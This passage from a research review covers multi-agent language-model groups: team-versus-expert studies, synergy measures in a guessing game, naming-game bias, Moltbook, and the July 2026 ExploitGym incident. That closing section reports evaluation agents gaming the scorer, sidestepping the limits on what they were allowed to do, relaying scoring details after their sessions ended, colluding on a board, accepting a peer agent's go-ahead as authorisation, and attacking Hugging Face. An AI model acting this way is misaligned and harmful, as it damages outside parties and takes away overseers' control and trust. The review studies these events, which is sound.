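The factor may still be useful for designing groups. Two existing programs use a task score to choose the connections in a network. Zhou and colleagues added a weighted prediction of the network's general score to that task score. The programs chose networks using four tasks, and the researchers tested those networks on the fifth. Scores rose by 4.6% on average. The largest improvement was in mathematics, from 0.81 to 0.91, and the smallest was 1.1%.

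It is unclear whether any of these numbers would hold for current models. The eight models are now old, and the researchers chose tasks that were moderately difficult for those models. Stronger models might all score near the maximum on some of these tasks, leaving little variation for a factor to explain. A new test would need harder tasks and a wider range of group members.

### Groups against their best member

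Janssens and colleagues distinguish research on the general factor from research on synergy. A group achieves strong synergy if it at least matches its best member, and whether it does depends heavily on what "best member" means.

Pappu and colleagues measured the shortfall of 6.3% to 41.1% against an ideal selector that picks a member with the right answer whenever there is one, so the "best member" can change from question to question. The table also compares the team with the single model that did best on the whole benchmark, which is an easier standard to meet. All scores are percentages of right answers.

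| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team | Team told who the expert is | Best single model | Ideal selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 44.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
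| MATH-500 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

On four of the five benchmarks, a team without hints scored within two points of its best model. With 100 questions per benchmark, differences that small could easily be due to chance. The team was clearly worse only on MATH-500, by 10.5 points. Discussion did better than a vote among independent answers on every benchmark, and doubled the score on Humanity's Last Exam.

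Teams that knew who the expert was beat the best single model on four benchmarks. The comparison is unfair because the experimenters chose the expert for each question by checking the members' answers against the answer key. The ideal selector's score also includes lucky guesses. If four agents guess independently on a question with four options, at least one will be right 68% of the time.

Pappu and colleagues provide better evidence that teams waste expertise, from experiments that controlled what each agent knew. In one, four agents had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. The error was the total distance between their ranking and NASA's. An agent given NASA's reasons had an error of 14.8 when it worked alone. When that agent joined three others who knew it was the expert, the team's error was 25.4. When all four agents had the reasons, the error was 16.2, so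 discussion alone did little harm. The team's larger error with one expert fits the habit of compromise described earlier.

An automatic search for better instructions ended up telling the agents to copy the expert exactly. With that instruction, the team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's 13.6. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert. These experiments used two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The result was less clear when each agent was an expert on a different candidate for student president and the team knew this. The gap was then 17.3%, with a standard error of 17.7%.

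### Choosing a draft or debating it

In *DeliberationBench*, Kaushal and Singh (2026) report a much larger failure. Five small models each wrote a draft answer to 270 questions. In the baseline, GPT-4o read the drafts and chose one. The alternatives were a blind ranking, scoring on several criteria, and a debate in which an agent defended each draft. The baseline won on 82.5% of questions, the debate on 13.8%, the ranking on 3.2% and the scoring on 0.6%.

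Kaushal and Singh call the baseline "best single", but it used drafts from all five models, and a stronger sixth model, GPT-4o, chose among them. The ranking and scoring methods used the weaker GPT-4o mini to choose. GPT-4o also judged which method had won, so it was often assessing its own selection. Claude 3.5 Haiku, as an alternative judge, agreed with 68.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

The experiment suggests that debate was a poor use of computation in this setting, because the debate used about two and a half times as much text as the baseline and GPT-4o also made the final choice afterward. It doesn't show that one model working alone beats a group.

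### Teams that beat people at having ideas

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*. They recruited 462 people, mostly students, in teams of three or six, and gave each team up to 12 minutes to find one creative solution to one of six problems, such as plastic waste or a disease that spreads when people say "sorry". Teams of language models worked on the same problems. GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea in a uniform style, and five people rated the ideas without knowing where they came from. The creativity score was novelty multiplied by usefulness.

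The language-model teams averaged 0.297 and the human teams 0.151. Hu and colleagues report this difference as a Cohen's d of 1.50, or 1.5 standard deviations. Nearly all of it came from novelty, as both kinds of team scored similarly for usefulness.

Most of this advantage didn't depend on teamwork, however. The table compares a single model with the best team arrangement for the same model.

| Model | Alone | Best team | Difference (Cohen's d) |
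|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.253 | 0.298 | 0.52 |
| o3, low reasoning effort | 0.289 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 0.306 | 0.345 | 0.39 |

A single model's lead over people was already about 70% to 80% as large as the best team's. The benefit of a team is probably somewhat smaller than it appears in the table, because choosing the best of several arrangements after seeing their scores favours those that scored well by chance.

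The type of discussion mattered a lot for GPT-4.1. Teams that only produced and rated ideas scored 0.212, less than one model alone, while teams that repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with the existing ones scored 0.308. For o3 with high reasoning effort, every type of discussion averaged between 0.322 and 0.345. Hu and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model's internal reasoning already provides some of what a discussion would add. Doubling a GPT-4.1 team from three members to six did not help, and neither did giving its members different personalities.

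These findings are compatible with those of Pappu and colleagues. When one member has the right answer, a compromise moves the team away from it. An unusual idea has no correct version to move away from, and most of the creative teams contained copies of one model, so no member of those teams knew much more than the others. A team can also revise such an idea and keep the old version if the revision is no better. In DeliberationBench, the debaters had to pick one of five finished drafts, so they could not improve a draft by revising it.

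### What rewards had to do with it

No model in these experiments learned from a reward for working with the others. Researchers used the accuracy and creativity scores to evaluate the groups or, in some cases, to choose their instructions and connections. The results therefore describe groups assembled from already trained models. A team trained on a shared score might learn to defer to an expert, but none of these studies tested that.

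An experiment from before language models did include learning. *Factors of Collective Intelligence* (Chmait, Dowe and colleagues, 2016) compared lone agents with groups of ten on grids where a "good" object and an "evil" one moved in repeating patterns. An agent gained reward near the good object and lost it near the evil one, and the group's score was its members' average reward. Agents could share a cell, so none could take another's reward, and anything that raised one agent's reward also raised the group's score. Wolpert and Tumer call private rewards with this property "factored".

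Groups whose members learned by updating one shared table of action values scored 0.403 on the smallest grid, compared with 0.252 for a lone learner. Ten agents gather more experience than one, so part of the gain may come from extra practice. Simple agents that didn't learn also did better when they pooled what they saw, scoring 0.211 on the largest grid, five times the score of a lone agent.

In another version, agents left artificial rewards in nearby cells to guide their neighbours. These rewards changed where the neighbours moved but did not count towards anyone's score, much like an internal reward supplied by other agents. They raised the score on the smallest grid from 0.337 to 0.403. The "factors" in the title of Chmait and colleagues' paper are influences on performance, such as communication and group size. Their groups all played versions of one game, so the study could not reveal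 a general ability across different tasks.

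## A guessing game without communication: measuring whether a group is more than its members

A group can score well because its members copy one strong agent, so a high score doesn't show that the members contribute different things. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for complementary contributions in the agents' behaviour instead, using a game psychologists designed for people. Each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After every round, all the agents hear whether the sum was too high or too low. They can't communicate, see one another's numbers or find out how many others are playing.

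Every agent receives the same external feedback, so none learns how much it contributed to the error. This is the credit-assignment problem again, although here the feedback is only text in the prompt.

### Why identical agents keep missing

Suppose the target is 83 and ten agents all use binary search, which means guessing the middle of the range that the feedback still allows. They all guess 25, then 12, 6, 9, 7 and 8, which gives sums of 250, 120, 60, 90, 70 and 80. They now know that 8 is too low and 9 is too high, and there is no whole number in between. If they switch back and forth, the sum alternates between 80 and 90 and never reaches 83, because ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten.

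The agents can solve the problem by taking different roles. If nine agents stay at 8, they contribute 72, and the tenth can continue the search alone. It tries 13 (a sum of 85, too high), then 10 (82, too low), then 11, which gives 83. But nobody tells the agents which of them should stay at 8.

Large groups of people partly work this out for themselves. *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011) tested 18 groups of 2 to 17 people. In groups of ten or more, a smaller share of members changed their number in any given round than in groups of two or three. Large groups finished sooner when their members differed more in how strongly they reacted to feedback. But when they heard only "too high" or "too low", large groups still needed about 12 rounds on average, compared with about 7 for the small groups.

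One person searching alone for a number between 51 and 100 would need fewer than five rounds. The game is therefore a poor test of whether groups can beat a single agent. Riedl claims only that the groups show synergy, not that they outperform a single agent.

### Information that only a pair carries

Riedl's measures build on mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

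I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. If Y is the result of such a toss, the mutual information is 1 bit when X always reveals the result and 0 when X has nothing to do with it.

The earlier example of synergy, in which two agents each hold a random bit, is a version of XOR, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The table compares XOR with two other ways a pair of inputs can carry information about an output. All values are in bits, and each input that isn't a copy is a fair coin toss.

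| Output | First input alone | Second input alone | Both together | Type of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of the two inputs | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |
| Copy of the first input, with the second unrelated | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique |
| Copy of both inputs, which are always equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |

Real data usually contain a mixture of these types. Information decomposition splits the total into parts that satisfy three equations:

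I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so researchers also need a definition of redundancy, and they disagree about which is best. A common choice is the minimum of the two individual values, I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Riedl used an older definition for his main results and the minimum as a check. He calls the minimum the more cautious choice because it tends to overstate redundancy, but this makes it a less strict test for synergy. Overstating redundancy by 0.1 bits lowers each unique part by 0.1 bits, so the synergistic part has to rise by 0.1 bits to keep the total the same.

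### Three tests for a group

Riedl first subtracted an equal share of the target from every guess, which is 8.3 for ten agents and a target of 83. He then sorted the results into a lower and a higher half. Below, X_k,t is the value for agent k in round t, and V_t is the group's error in that round, the sum minus the target. He applied three tests:

1. Pairwise synergy. For each pair of agents, take their two current values as the inputs and both of their next values, together, as the output. Calculate the synergistic part, then take the median over all pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs.
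2. Whole minus parts. Calculate how well the group's current error predicts its next error, then subtract what each agent's value predicts by itself: S = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ I(X_k,t; V_t+1).
3. Gain of a triplet. Calculate I₃, the information that three agents' current values carry together about the group's next error. Subtract the information carried by the best pair among them to get the gain, G₃. Take the median of each over all 120 triplets.

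Suppose the group's current error carries 0.6 bits of information about its next error, and each of ten agents carries 0.03 bits. S is then 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the total predicts something that the separate agents don't. If each agent instead carries the same 0.2 bits, the sum counts that shared information ten times and comes to 2 bits. The group's information, the first term in S, can't exceed 1 bit when the error has only two categories, so S is negative however much synergy the group has. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that redundancy can hide synergy. The pairwise test avoids this problem by separating synergy from redundancy, but it can't detect synergy that needs three or more agents.

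### What shuffling the record rules out

Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled records of the same games. One kind of shuffle swaps the numbers among the agents within each round. The sum stays the same, but the number that agent 4 named may now belong to agent 9. If a score is just as high after this shuffle, it doesn't depend on particular agents keeping particular roles.

The other kind disrupts time. Riedl's main text describes shifting the agents' records in time, which keeps each agent's own habits but breaks its alignment with the others. If a score stays high after this shift, it could come from ten agents that never adapt to each other. His appendix describes cutting the record into blocks of two rounds and reordering the blocks for all agents together. A score above this shuffled level is weaker evidence of coordination, because the reordering leaves the agents aligned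 within each round. Agents that merely follow the same feedback could produce such a score.

To address this objection, Riedl also simulated agents that follow binary search and ignore one another, and removed their expected behaviour from the data. The results depended heavily on this choice of baseline.

### Ten agents and three prompts

In preliminary games, Riedl varied the group size from 3 to 15 and the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, from 0 to 1. He ran 50 groups of GPT-4.1 agents for each combination, 7,150 in all. Each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8%, which would lower a 60% chance of winning to about 58%. Going from 3 members to 15 would cut the odds by more than 60%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50%, perhaps because randomness makes copies of one model less alike.

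The main experiment ran 200 groups of ten agents for each of three prompts, at a temperature of 1. The plain prompt described the game. The persona prompt added a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the persona and told each agent to think through what the others might guess, a kind of reasoning about other minds that psychologists call "theory of mind".

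| Result | Plain | Persona | Persona and reasoning about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| S above its shuffled level | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| I₃ above its shuffled level | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| G₃ | Slightly positive (p = 0.026) | About 0 | About 0 |

The prompts changed how the agents coordinated, but the groups' success rates in the game did not differ significantly across the three conditions.

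With the third prompt, small sets of agents predicted the group's next error well, but adding a third agent to the best pair barely improved the prediction. Riedl concludes that agents in these groups aligned with each other in pairs, which makes the group stable but its information largely redundant. He also found more lasting differences between agents when they had personas, and even more with the third prompt. In one group, an agent chose 6 because it expected others to pick 4 or 5 and somebody else to pick 7 or 8.

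Reasoning about others may not be the only cause of these changes. The third prompt also told the agents to think step by step, consider who might be guessing higher or lower, and adjust their own guesses to complement the group, which is close to telling them to take on the roles Riedl was looking for. No condition used this instruction without personas. All three prompts recommended binary search, the strategy that fails when everyone follows it, so even the plain prompt was not neutral.

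Neither the agents' particular personas nor the variety of personas in a group made a detectable difference. It seems to have been enough that the agents had different characters at all.

### Other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per prompt. The table gives the percentage of groups that hit the target.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and reasoning about others |
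|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51 | 71 | 58 |

Personas raised the success rate of every model, by up to 20 points. Adding the instruction about others lowered it for three of the four models. Riedl emphasises that the larger models still did better with personas and the instruction together than with the plain prompt, but the personas seem to account for most of the benefit.

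Different roles were not enough for success either. Llama 3.1 8B showed significant differences between agents in 86% of its plain groups, yet only 11% of those groups won. Most of the groups that failed kept overshooting in both directions.

Qwen3's agents often got stuck reasoning in circles when the feedback seemed contradictory, for instance when 8 had been too low and 9 too high. Many recognised that the group was oscillating but couldn't settle on an answer. Riedl added an instruction to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once. This makes Qwen3's results hard to compare with the others, because groups solve the game partly by having some agents repeat their guesses.

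### How much short games can reveal

Mutual information estimated from a few rounds is usually too high. The pairwise test sorts each pair's current values into four combinations and their next values into another four, which makes 16 categories. With only 15 transitions, many categories are empty, and chance patterns look like information. By a standard approximation, the estimate is about 0.4 bits too high on average for agents that guess at random. The same approximation puts each term of S about 0.05 bits too high. S adds one term and subtracts ten, so its estimate is about 0.4 bits too low.

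Riedl reduced the error by adding half a count to every category and subtracting the median score of the shuffled records. A corrected score above zero therefore means that the group scored higher than the median of its shuffled records. It does not necessarily mean that S is above zero. The largest corrected value he reports for S is 4.9 bits, although S itself cannot exceed 1 bit. The median corrected value was 0.07 bits after he removed steady trends over time.

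For S, only about 3.5% of groups were significant on their own, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, but the combined result for all 600 groups was highly significant. This suggests a slight shift across many groups rather than strong synergy in a few.

The pairwise results depended on the baseline. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and removed steady trends, groups with the plain and persona prompts passed the test and those with the third prompt did not (p = 0.99). When he removed the behaviour of the simulated binary-search agents instead, only groups with the third prompt passed (p = 0.025). He considers the second comparison stricter, and it excludes agents that only follow the feedback. But because the two comparisons gave opposite results, it is hard to say which prompts produced synergy.

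A positive score may not be unusual, since *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) reports that synergy is common in large systems in general. Comparing groups with each other, or with a good baseline, is therefore more informative than finding that synergy is present.

The link to performance is also tentative. Games end when the group wins, so the least successful groups have the most time to develop patterns. Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds and adjusted for the 23% of groups that had finished earlier. Only the two together predicted success (p = 0.014), with each unit of redundancy increasing the effect of synergy on the odds of success by 27%. He estimated that the third prompt raised the chance of winning by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, but this fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). Because he randomized the prompts but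 not the synergy, something else about the successful groups may explain the link.

### Predictable errors and wrong goals

None of the three tests measures whether the error is shrinking. The ten agents that alternate between 80 and 90 have a perfectly predictable error, and any three of them carry the full 1 bit about the next error, yet they will never win. Their S is 1 − 10 = −9, which does indicate that they are copies. Subtracting the shuffled score also removes this pattern from I₃, because reordering blocks of two rounds leaves a perfect alternation unchanged. A corrected I₃ near zero can therefore come from regular swings as well as from disorder. Riedl describes the plain groups as chaotic, but some of them may have been oscillating.

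Synergy can also serve a goal the designer doesn't want. Suppose several selling agents keep prices high by taking turns to make the lowest offer. Each agent's offers look competitive, and the pattern appears only when someone examines all the agents' offers together. These agents could score well on the pairwise test, which doesn't refer to any goal. Riedl and Rosas accept only synergy about task-relevant outcomes as a sign of emergence, but they note that the theory doesn't determine which outcome to measure. An observer who measures only the number of sales could miss the price-fixing.

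*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) uses mutual information between pairs of agents to look for secret groupings. This method can miss patterns that appear only when three or more agents are considered together, and it can't by itself distinguish agents that influence each other from agents that received the same input. The paper's test on a language model compared positions in the text a single model was processing, not separate agents exchanging messages.

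*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) also looks inside a single system, measuring synergy between the components of one language model. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) applies related measures to the internal representations of reinforcement-learning agents, where they predicted the final reward. Riedl and Rosas also study people working with an AI system, and report that the people improved even on questions the system couldn't solve alone. But their worked example for groups of artificial agents is still the guessing game, so it isn't yet clear whether the tests give useful results for agents that talk, use tools or divide up work.

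### A reward for staying put

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) directly compared what language models did with what people did in the 2011 experiment, without measuring synergy. In half of the games, players also learned how far off the sum was. This helped people much more than models, which tended to overreact. If the sum was 20 too high, human groups lowered it by about 15 on average, while groups of models lowered it by about 28 and ended up too low.

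In games where players were told the size of the error, 19% of people in large groups also kept the same number throughout, but no agent in any group of language models did. Some models nevertheless did well with simpler feedback. In groups of four to seven that were told only "too high" or "too low", DeepSeek-V3 with step-by-step reasoning needed 7.6 rounds on average, fewer than people needed.

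Mixing models did not help by itself. Groups of four or more that mixed three models solved none of the games in which they were told the size of the error. Maini and colleagues also told agents to develop a consistent role unlike anyone else's, and showed them the group's sum. Performance got worse in five of six comparisons. However, they tried this only in groups of two or three, whereas people had developed different roles in large groups.

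They then trained a small Qwen model to repeat its previous guess. It received a reward of 1 if it did so and gave a sensible reason, 0 if it changed its guess, and −0.25 if it repeated the guess but gave an incoherent or contradictory reason. Another model judged the reasons. This reward is internal because it doesn't depend on whether the group hits the target.

Before training, the model almost never repeated a guess, and by the end it almost always did. If every agent repeats its guess, a wrong sum never changes. Groups that used versions from partway through training often solved more games, and in fewer rounds, than groups that used versions from the start or the end. The researchers tested the versions on few games, so the best amount of training is uncertain, and as with CoMAS, only an external score can identify it.

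## Large populations of agents: a naming game, Moltbook and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Riedl's guessing game had at most 15 players. In a population of hundreds or thousands, each agent usually deals with only a few others, and the population's behavior depends on how the effects of those encounters spread and whether the agents have a common score. In a naming game, two agents score points by agreeing. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has no common score. In an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, each agent had its own task and score, but many of them faced the same obstacle.

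### Agreeing on a word, two agents at a time

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied populations ranging from two agents to thousands. Each encounter in their game works as follows:

1. The simulation picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent names one of two words, such as "her" or "his", without knowing the other's choice.
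3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If they don't, both lose 50.
4. Each agent adds the two words and the result to its memory, which holds its last five encounters.

The player's goal in the prompt is to score as many points as possible, and there is no mention of a wider population. The points aren't used to train the model. Even so, nearly every population ends up using a single word. An agent whose recent partners said "her" becomes more likely to say it too, and its next partner then remembers hearing it.

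Running thousands of language models through this game would be expensive, so Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word for every possible memory. A memory holds up to five encounters, each with four possible combinations of words, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. The simulated agents then drew their words from the recorded probabilities. Where the researchers also ran the models directly, the results agreed closely.

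### How a group's preference can differ from its members'

Each population consisted of copies of one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or Qwen's QwQ-32B. The researchers chose eleven pairs of words to test because earlier work had linked them to bias in language models. They measured a single agent's bias by its first choice, before it had any memories, and a group's bias by how often it settled on each word in 1,000 runs.

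Groups of 24 agents differed from single agents in three ways. Llama and GPT-4o agents initially favoured "Mexican" over "American", and groups of them settled on "Mexican" even more often than this preference suggested. Given "White" and "African", the agents had no initial preference, but the groups favoured "African". Given "straight" and "gay", the agents initially preferred "straight", but the groups favoured "gay". Groups also differed by model, with Qwen and Phi agents converging on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference.

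A group's preference became stronger as the group grew. GPT-4o groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of 100 98%, and groups of 1,000 practically always. Two agents were enough to make the result certain for Llama with "short" and "tall", but for Qwen with "Black" and "White", chance still played a part in groups of up to about 10,000. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more.

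A made-up example shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose agents remember only their last encounter and repeat any word that matched. At first, 65% say A and 35% say B. After a mismatch, those that said A switch to B 70% of the time, while those that said B stay with it 50% of the time. On average, then, 60% of the agents from mismatched pairs say B next. If x is the share of agents saying B, its value in the next round of a very large group is:

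x_next = x² + 2x(1 − x) · 0.6

The first term is the share of agents in pairs that agreed on B, and 2x(1 − x) is the share in mismatched pairs. From 0.35, x rises to 0.40, 0.44, 0.49 and 0.54, and approaches 1. A very large group therefore always ends up with B, although most members initially preferred A. Two agents playing only with each other settle on A about 56% of the time, because they often agree on A straight away and never change. A small group can reach agreement by luck before members' reactions to mismatches have much effect.

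Flint and colleagues used a more detailed equation of the same kind, which follows the share x_k of agents that have each memory k:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i · x_j · P_k(i, j)

Here P_k(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents that lose memory k, and the sums count those that acquire it. The equation describes an infinitely large population, where random fluctuations average out. For most models and word pairs, agreement on the favoured word is stable, meaning a few dissenters can't overturn it. Agreement on the other word is sometimes stable too, but a large population doesn't reach it from its usual starting point. For Llama with "less" and "more", neither agreement is stable, and large groups keep using both words.

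Flint and colleagues call the gap between individual and group preferences "collective misalignment". They don't mean a conflict with human values, and they make no claim about which word a group should choose. But anyone testing agents before release couldn't detect a group's bias from its score, because both words earn the same points. A test with three GPT-4o agents would also poorly predict what 1,000 would do.

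It is uncertain how far this carries over to working agents. Every population consisted of copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other. The prompt also asked the model to predict the choice of a "Player 1" rather than play the game itself, which made its safety training less likely to interfere. When agents gave short reasons for their choices in another version, bias again appeared and grew with group size, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur in that version.

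### Two million agents with no common task

Moltbook hosts more than two million agents, which post, comment and vote. They run on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model a memory and keeps it browsing and posting. No agent has to answer another. *Superminds Test* added "probing agents", accounts that looked like ordinary members but posted tasks with known answers. The tasks had three levels of difficulty, so that researchers could trace failure at a hard task to a missing simpler skill.

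| What the agents had to do | Task | Posts | Posts with no reply from ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason together | Expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 | 98.4% |
| Combine information | School mathematics with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90.3% |
| Respond to each other | Continue a count, such as 3, 6, 9 | 50 | 70% |

On the expert questions, GPT-5.2 working alone scored 7.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 15.7%. Ordinary Moltbook agents gave at least one correct answer to four of the 2,158 questions, or 0.19%. A judging model that read each discussion as a whole found that three had reached the right answer, so discussion added nothing to what individual commenters had contributed.

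Most of this gap comes from questions that received no comments rather than from wrong answers. On the 35 questions that did receive comments, Moltbook agents answered four correctly, GPT-5.2 five and Claude seven. These numbers are too small to rank the three reliably. When the researchers ran the two models on the same 35 questions again, GPT-5.2 got three right and Claude six. Both models worked without extended reasoning, so the comparison may also understate what a single model can do.

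The comments were not much help to other models either. The researchers removed explicit answers from the discussions and gave the rest to nine models as extra material. Three models answered more questions correctly than before, one did equally well and five did worse. Of the 111 comments, 76.5% were superficial or irrelevant, many of them praise or expressions of interest.

### The agents or the platform?

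The mathematics problems suggest that the agents could combine information when they tried. One post asked how many points a basketball player had scored in four years, and separate comments gave the number of games per year and the points per game. Ordinary agents made 12 attempts at such problems, and 11 were correct. However, these agents chose to reply, so they may have been more capable or more attentive than the rest.

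The results of the counting task are less favourable to the agents. Of the 17 comments, six continued the count correctly, ten were off-topic or spam, and one had the wrong format. This might not reflect the models' abilities, since an account that its owner had set up for advertising would post advertisements there too.

*Superminds Test* attributes the poor results to sparse and shallow interaction. Across the platform, discussions usually ended after one round of replies. Popular posts attracted more agents but rarely led to longer exchanges. Adding members to such a network produces more posts but doesn't ensure that anybody reads or builds on them.

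This explanation fits the evidence, but the experiment can't separate the agents' habits from the platform's design. Agents may have read an unanswered post and ignored it, or never seen it. Votes may also favour entertaining posts over correct answers. A better test would use the same models and change the platform's rules, for instance by assigning every question to several agents or rewarding useful replies. If the agents then solved more problems together, the platform would be the more likely cause. Because Moltbook is a single society, its results can't establish or rule out a general group factor.

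### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI collaborated extensively even though the company meant to keep them apart. They were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents found a way to message one another on an improvised board, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly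 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of its tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any of the company's models, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

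Within hours, the agents found a shortcut that gave them the hidden text. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text, so they spent days looking for ways to make their answers seem legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, and agents could have passed just by submitting the text.

The agents had no group score, but one agent's success didn't reduce another's chances, so information about the scorer seemed useful to every agent that was stuck. This gave the agents a reason to collaborate that Moltbook's members lacked, although the two populations also differed in their models, their tasks and how long they could work.

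### Sharing findings and dividing the work

The main board began with a request for ideas from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, the board held 37,386 messages with information or ideas and 19,261 with questions or requests, along with thousands of files.

About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task and a larger budget. The first agent passed on its findings and a list of unfinished projects. The second agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. METR estimates that it wrote about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face, so no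 single agent controlled the whole effort.

The agents also developed conventions. When the main list of messages became too long, one agent created a personal mailbox and asked others to reply there. Another agent had apparently tried the same thing a few hours earlier, but nobody used its mailbox. The second attempt caught on, and at least one later agent explicitly copied it. This convention made replies easier to find, whereas the choice between two words in the naming game had no practical benefit.

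Other conventions let agents claim a job, ask others to wait, or veto a proposal. Once, a shared file disappeared and the agent in charge of it didn't reply. A teammate with a backup looked up how the group had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The first agent later thanked the teammate. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began adding digital signatures to their messages. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check these signatures.

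The coordination often failed. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then treated their silence as consent. OpenAI describes agents that blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent probably couldn't have reached alone. For example, an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't see what the scorer does next. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped. This wouldn't have helped a lone agent, because it would have stopped running before it could read the information.

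But the group did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied, and METR couldn't determine how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction. An agent could have scored just as well on the evaluation by skipping all this work and submitting the shortcut answer at once.

### Taking risks for other agents

Some experiments could give the other agents useful information but cause the agent running them to fail its own task. Cleaning the river in Cleanup posed a similar dilemma. Many OpenAI agents still volunteered for these experiments, and the coordinator also assigned recruiters to find volunteers among agents with little budget left.

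The volunteers often had little to lose. One recruiter told an agent that its score was already worthless because it had seen the shortcut answer, but that its experiment could save hundreds of others. The agent that first proposed collecting information after submission later removed its experiment because it estimated that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the group. This behaviour is consistent with agents being willing to help when they risked little, but gives less reason to think they would have given up a likely success for the group.

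METR counted 533 agents as active on the board around the time of the attack, and more than 90% of them joined in. Participation rose sharply from about 20% after one agent showed that the attack could work. It's hard to tell how much of the rise came from imitation, because that demonstration also gave every stuck agent a new reason to take part.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and refused to join, while others had doubts but continued. OpenAI described one case in which an agent noted that its instructions didn't permit harming outside systems, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give it.

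### What the evidence says about motive

METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked, not at stealing answers. The attack grew out of projects to trick the scorer, and many participants already had the hidden text or had concluded that their task was impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter summary of the findings, reports that learning about the scorer was also the most common reason agents gave in their written reasoning. Other agents wrote that they were looking for solutions to specific tasks, or for access and credentials the group could use.

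OpenAI's account puts more emphasis than the other on agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. It also says that many agents continued the attack because of what they believed about the scorer. Both motives were probably present.

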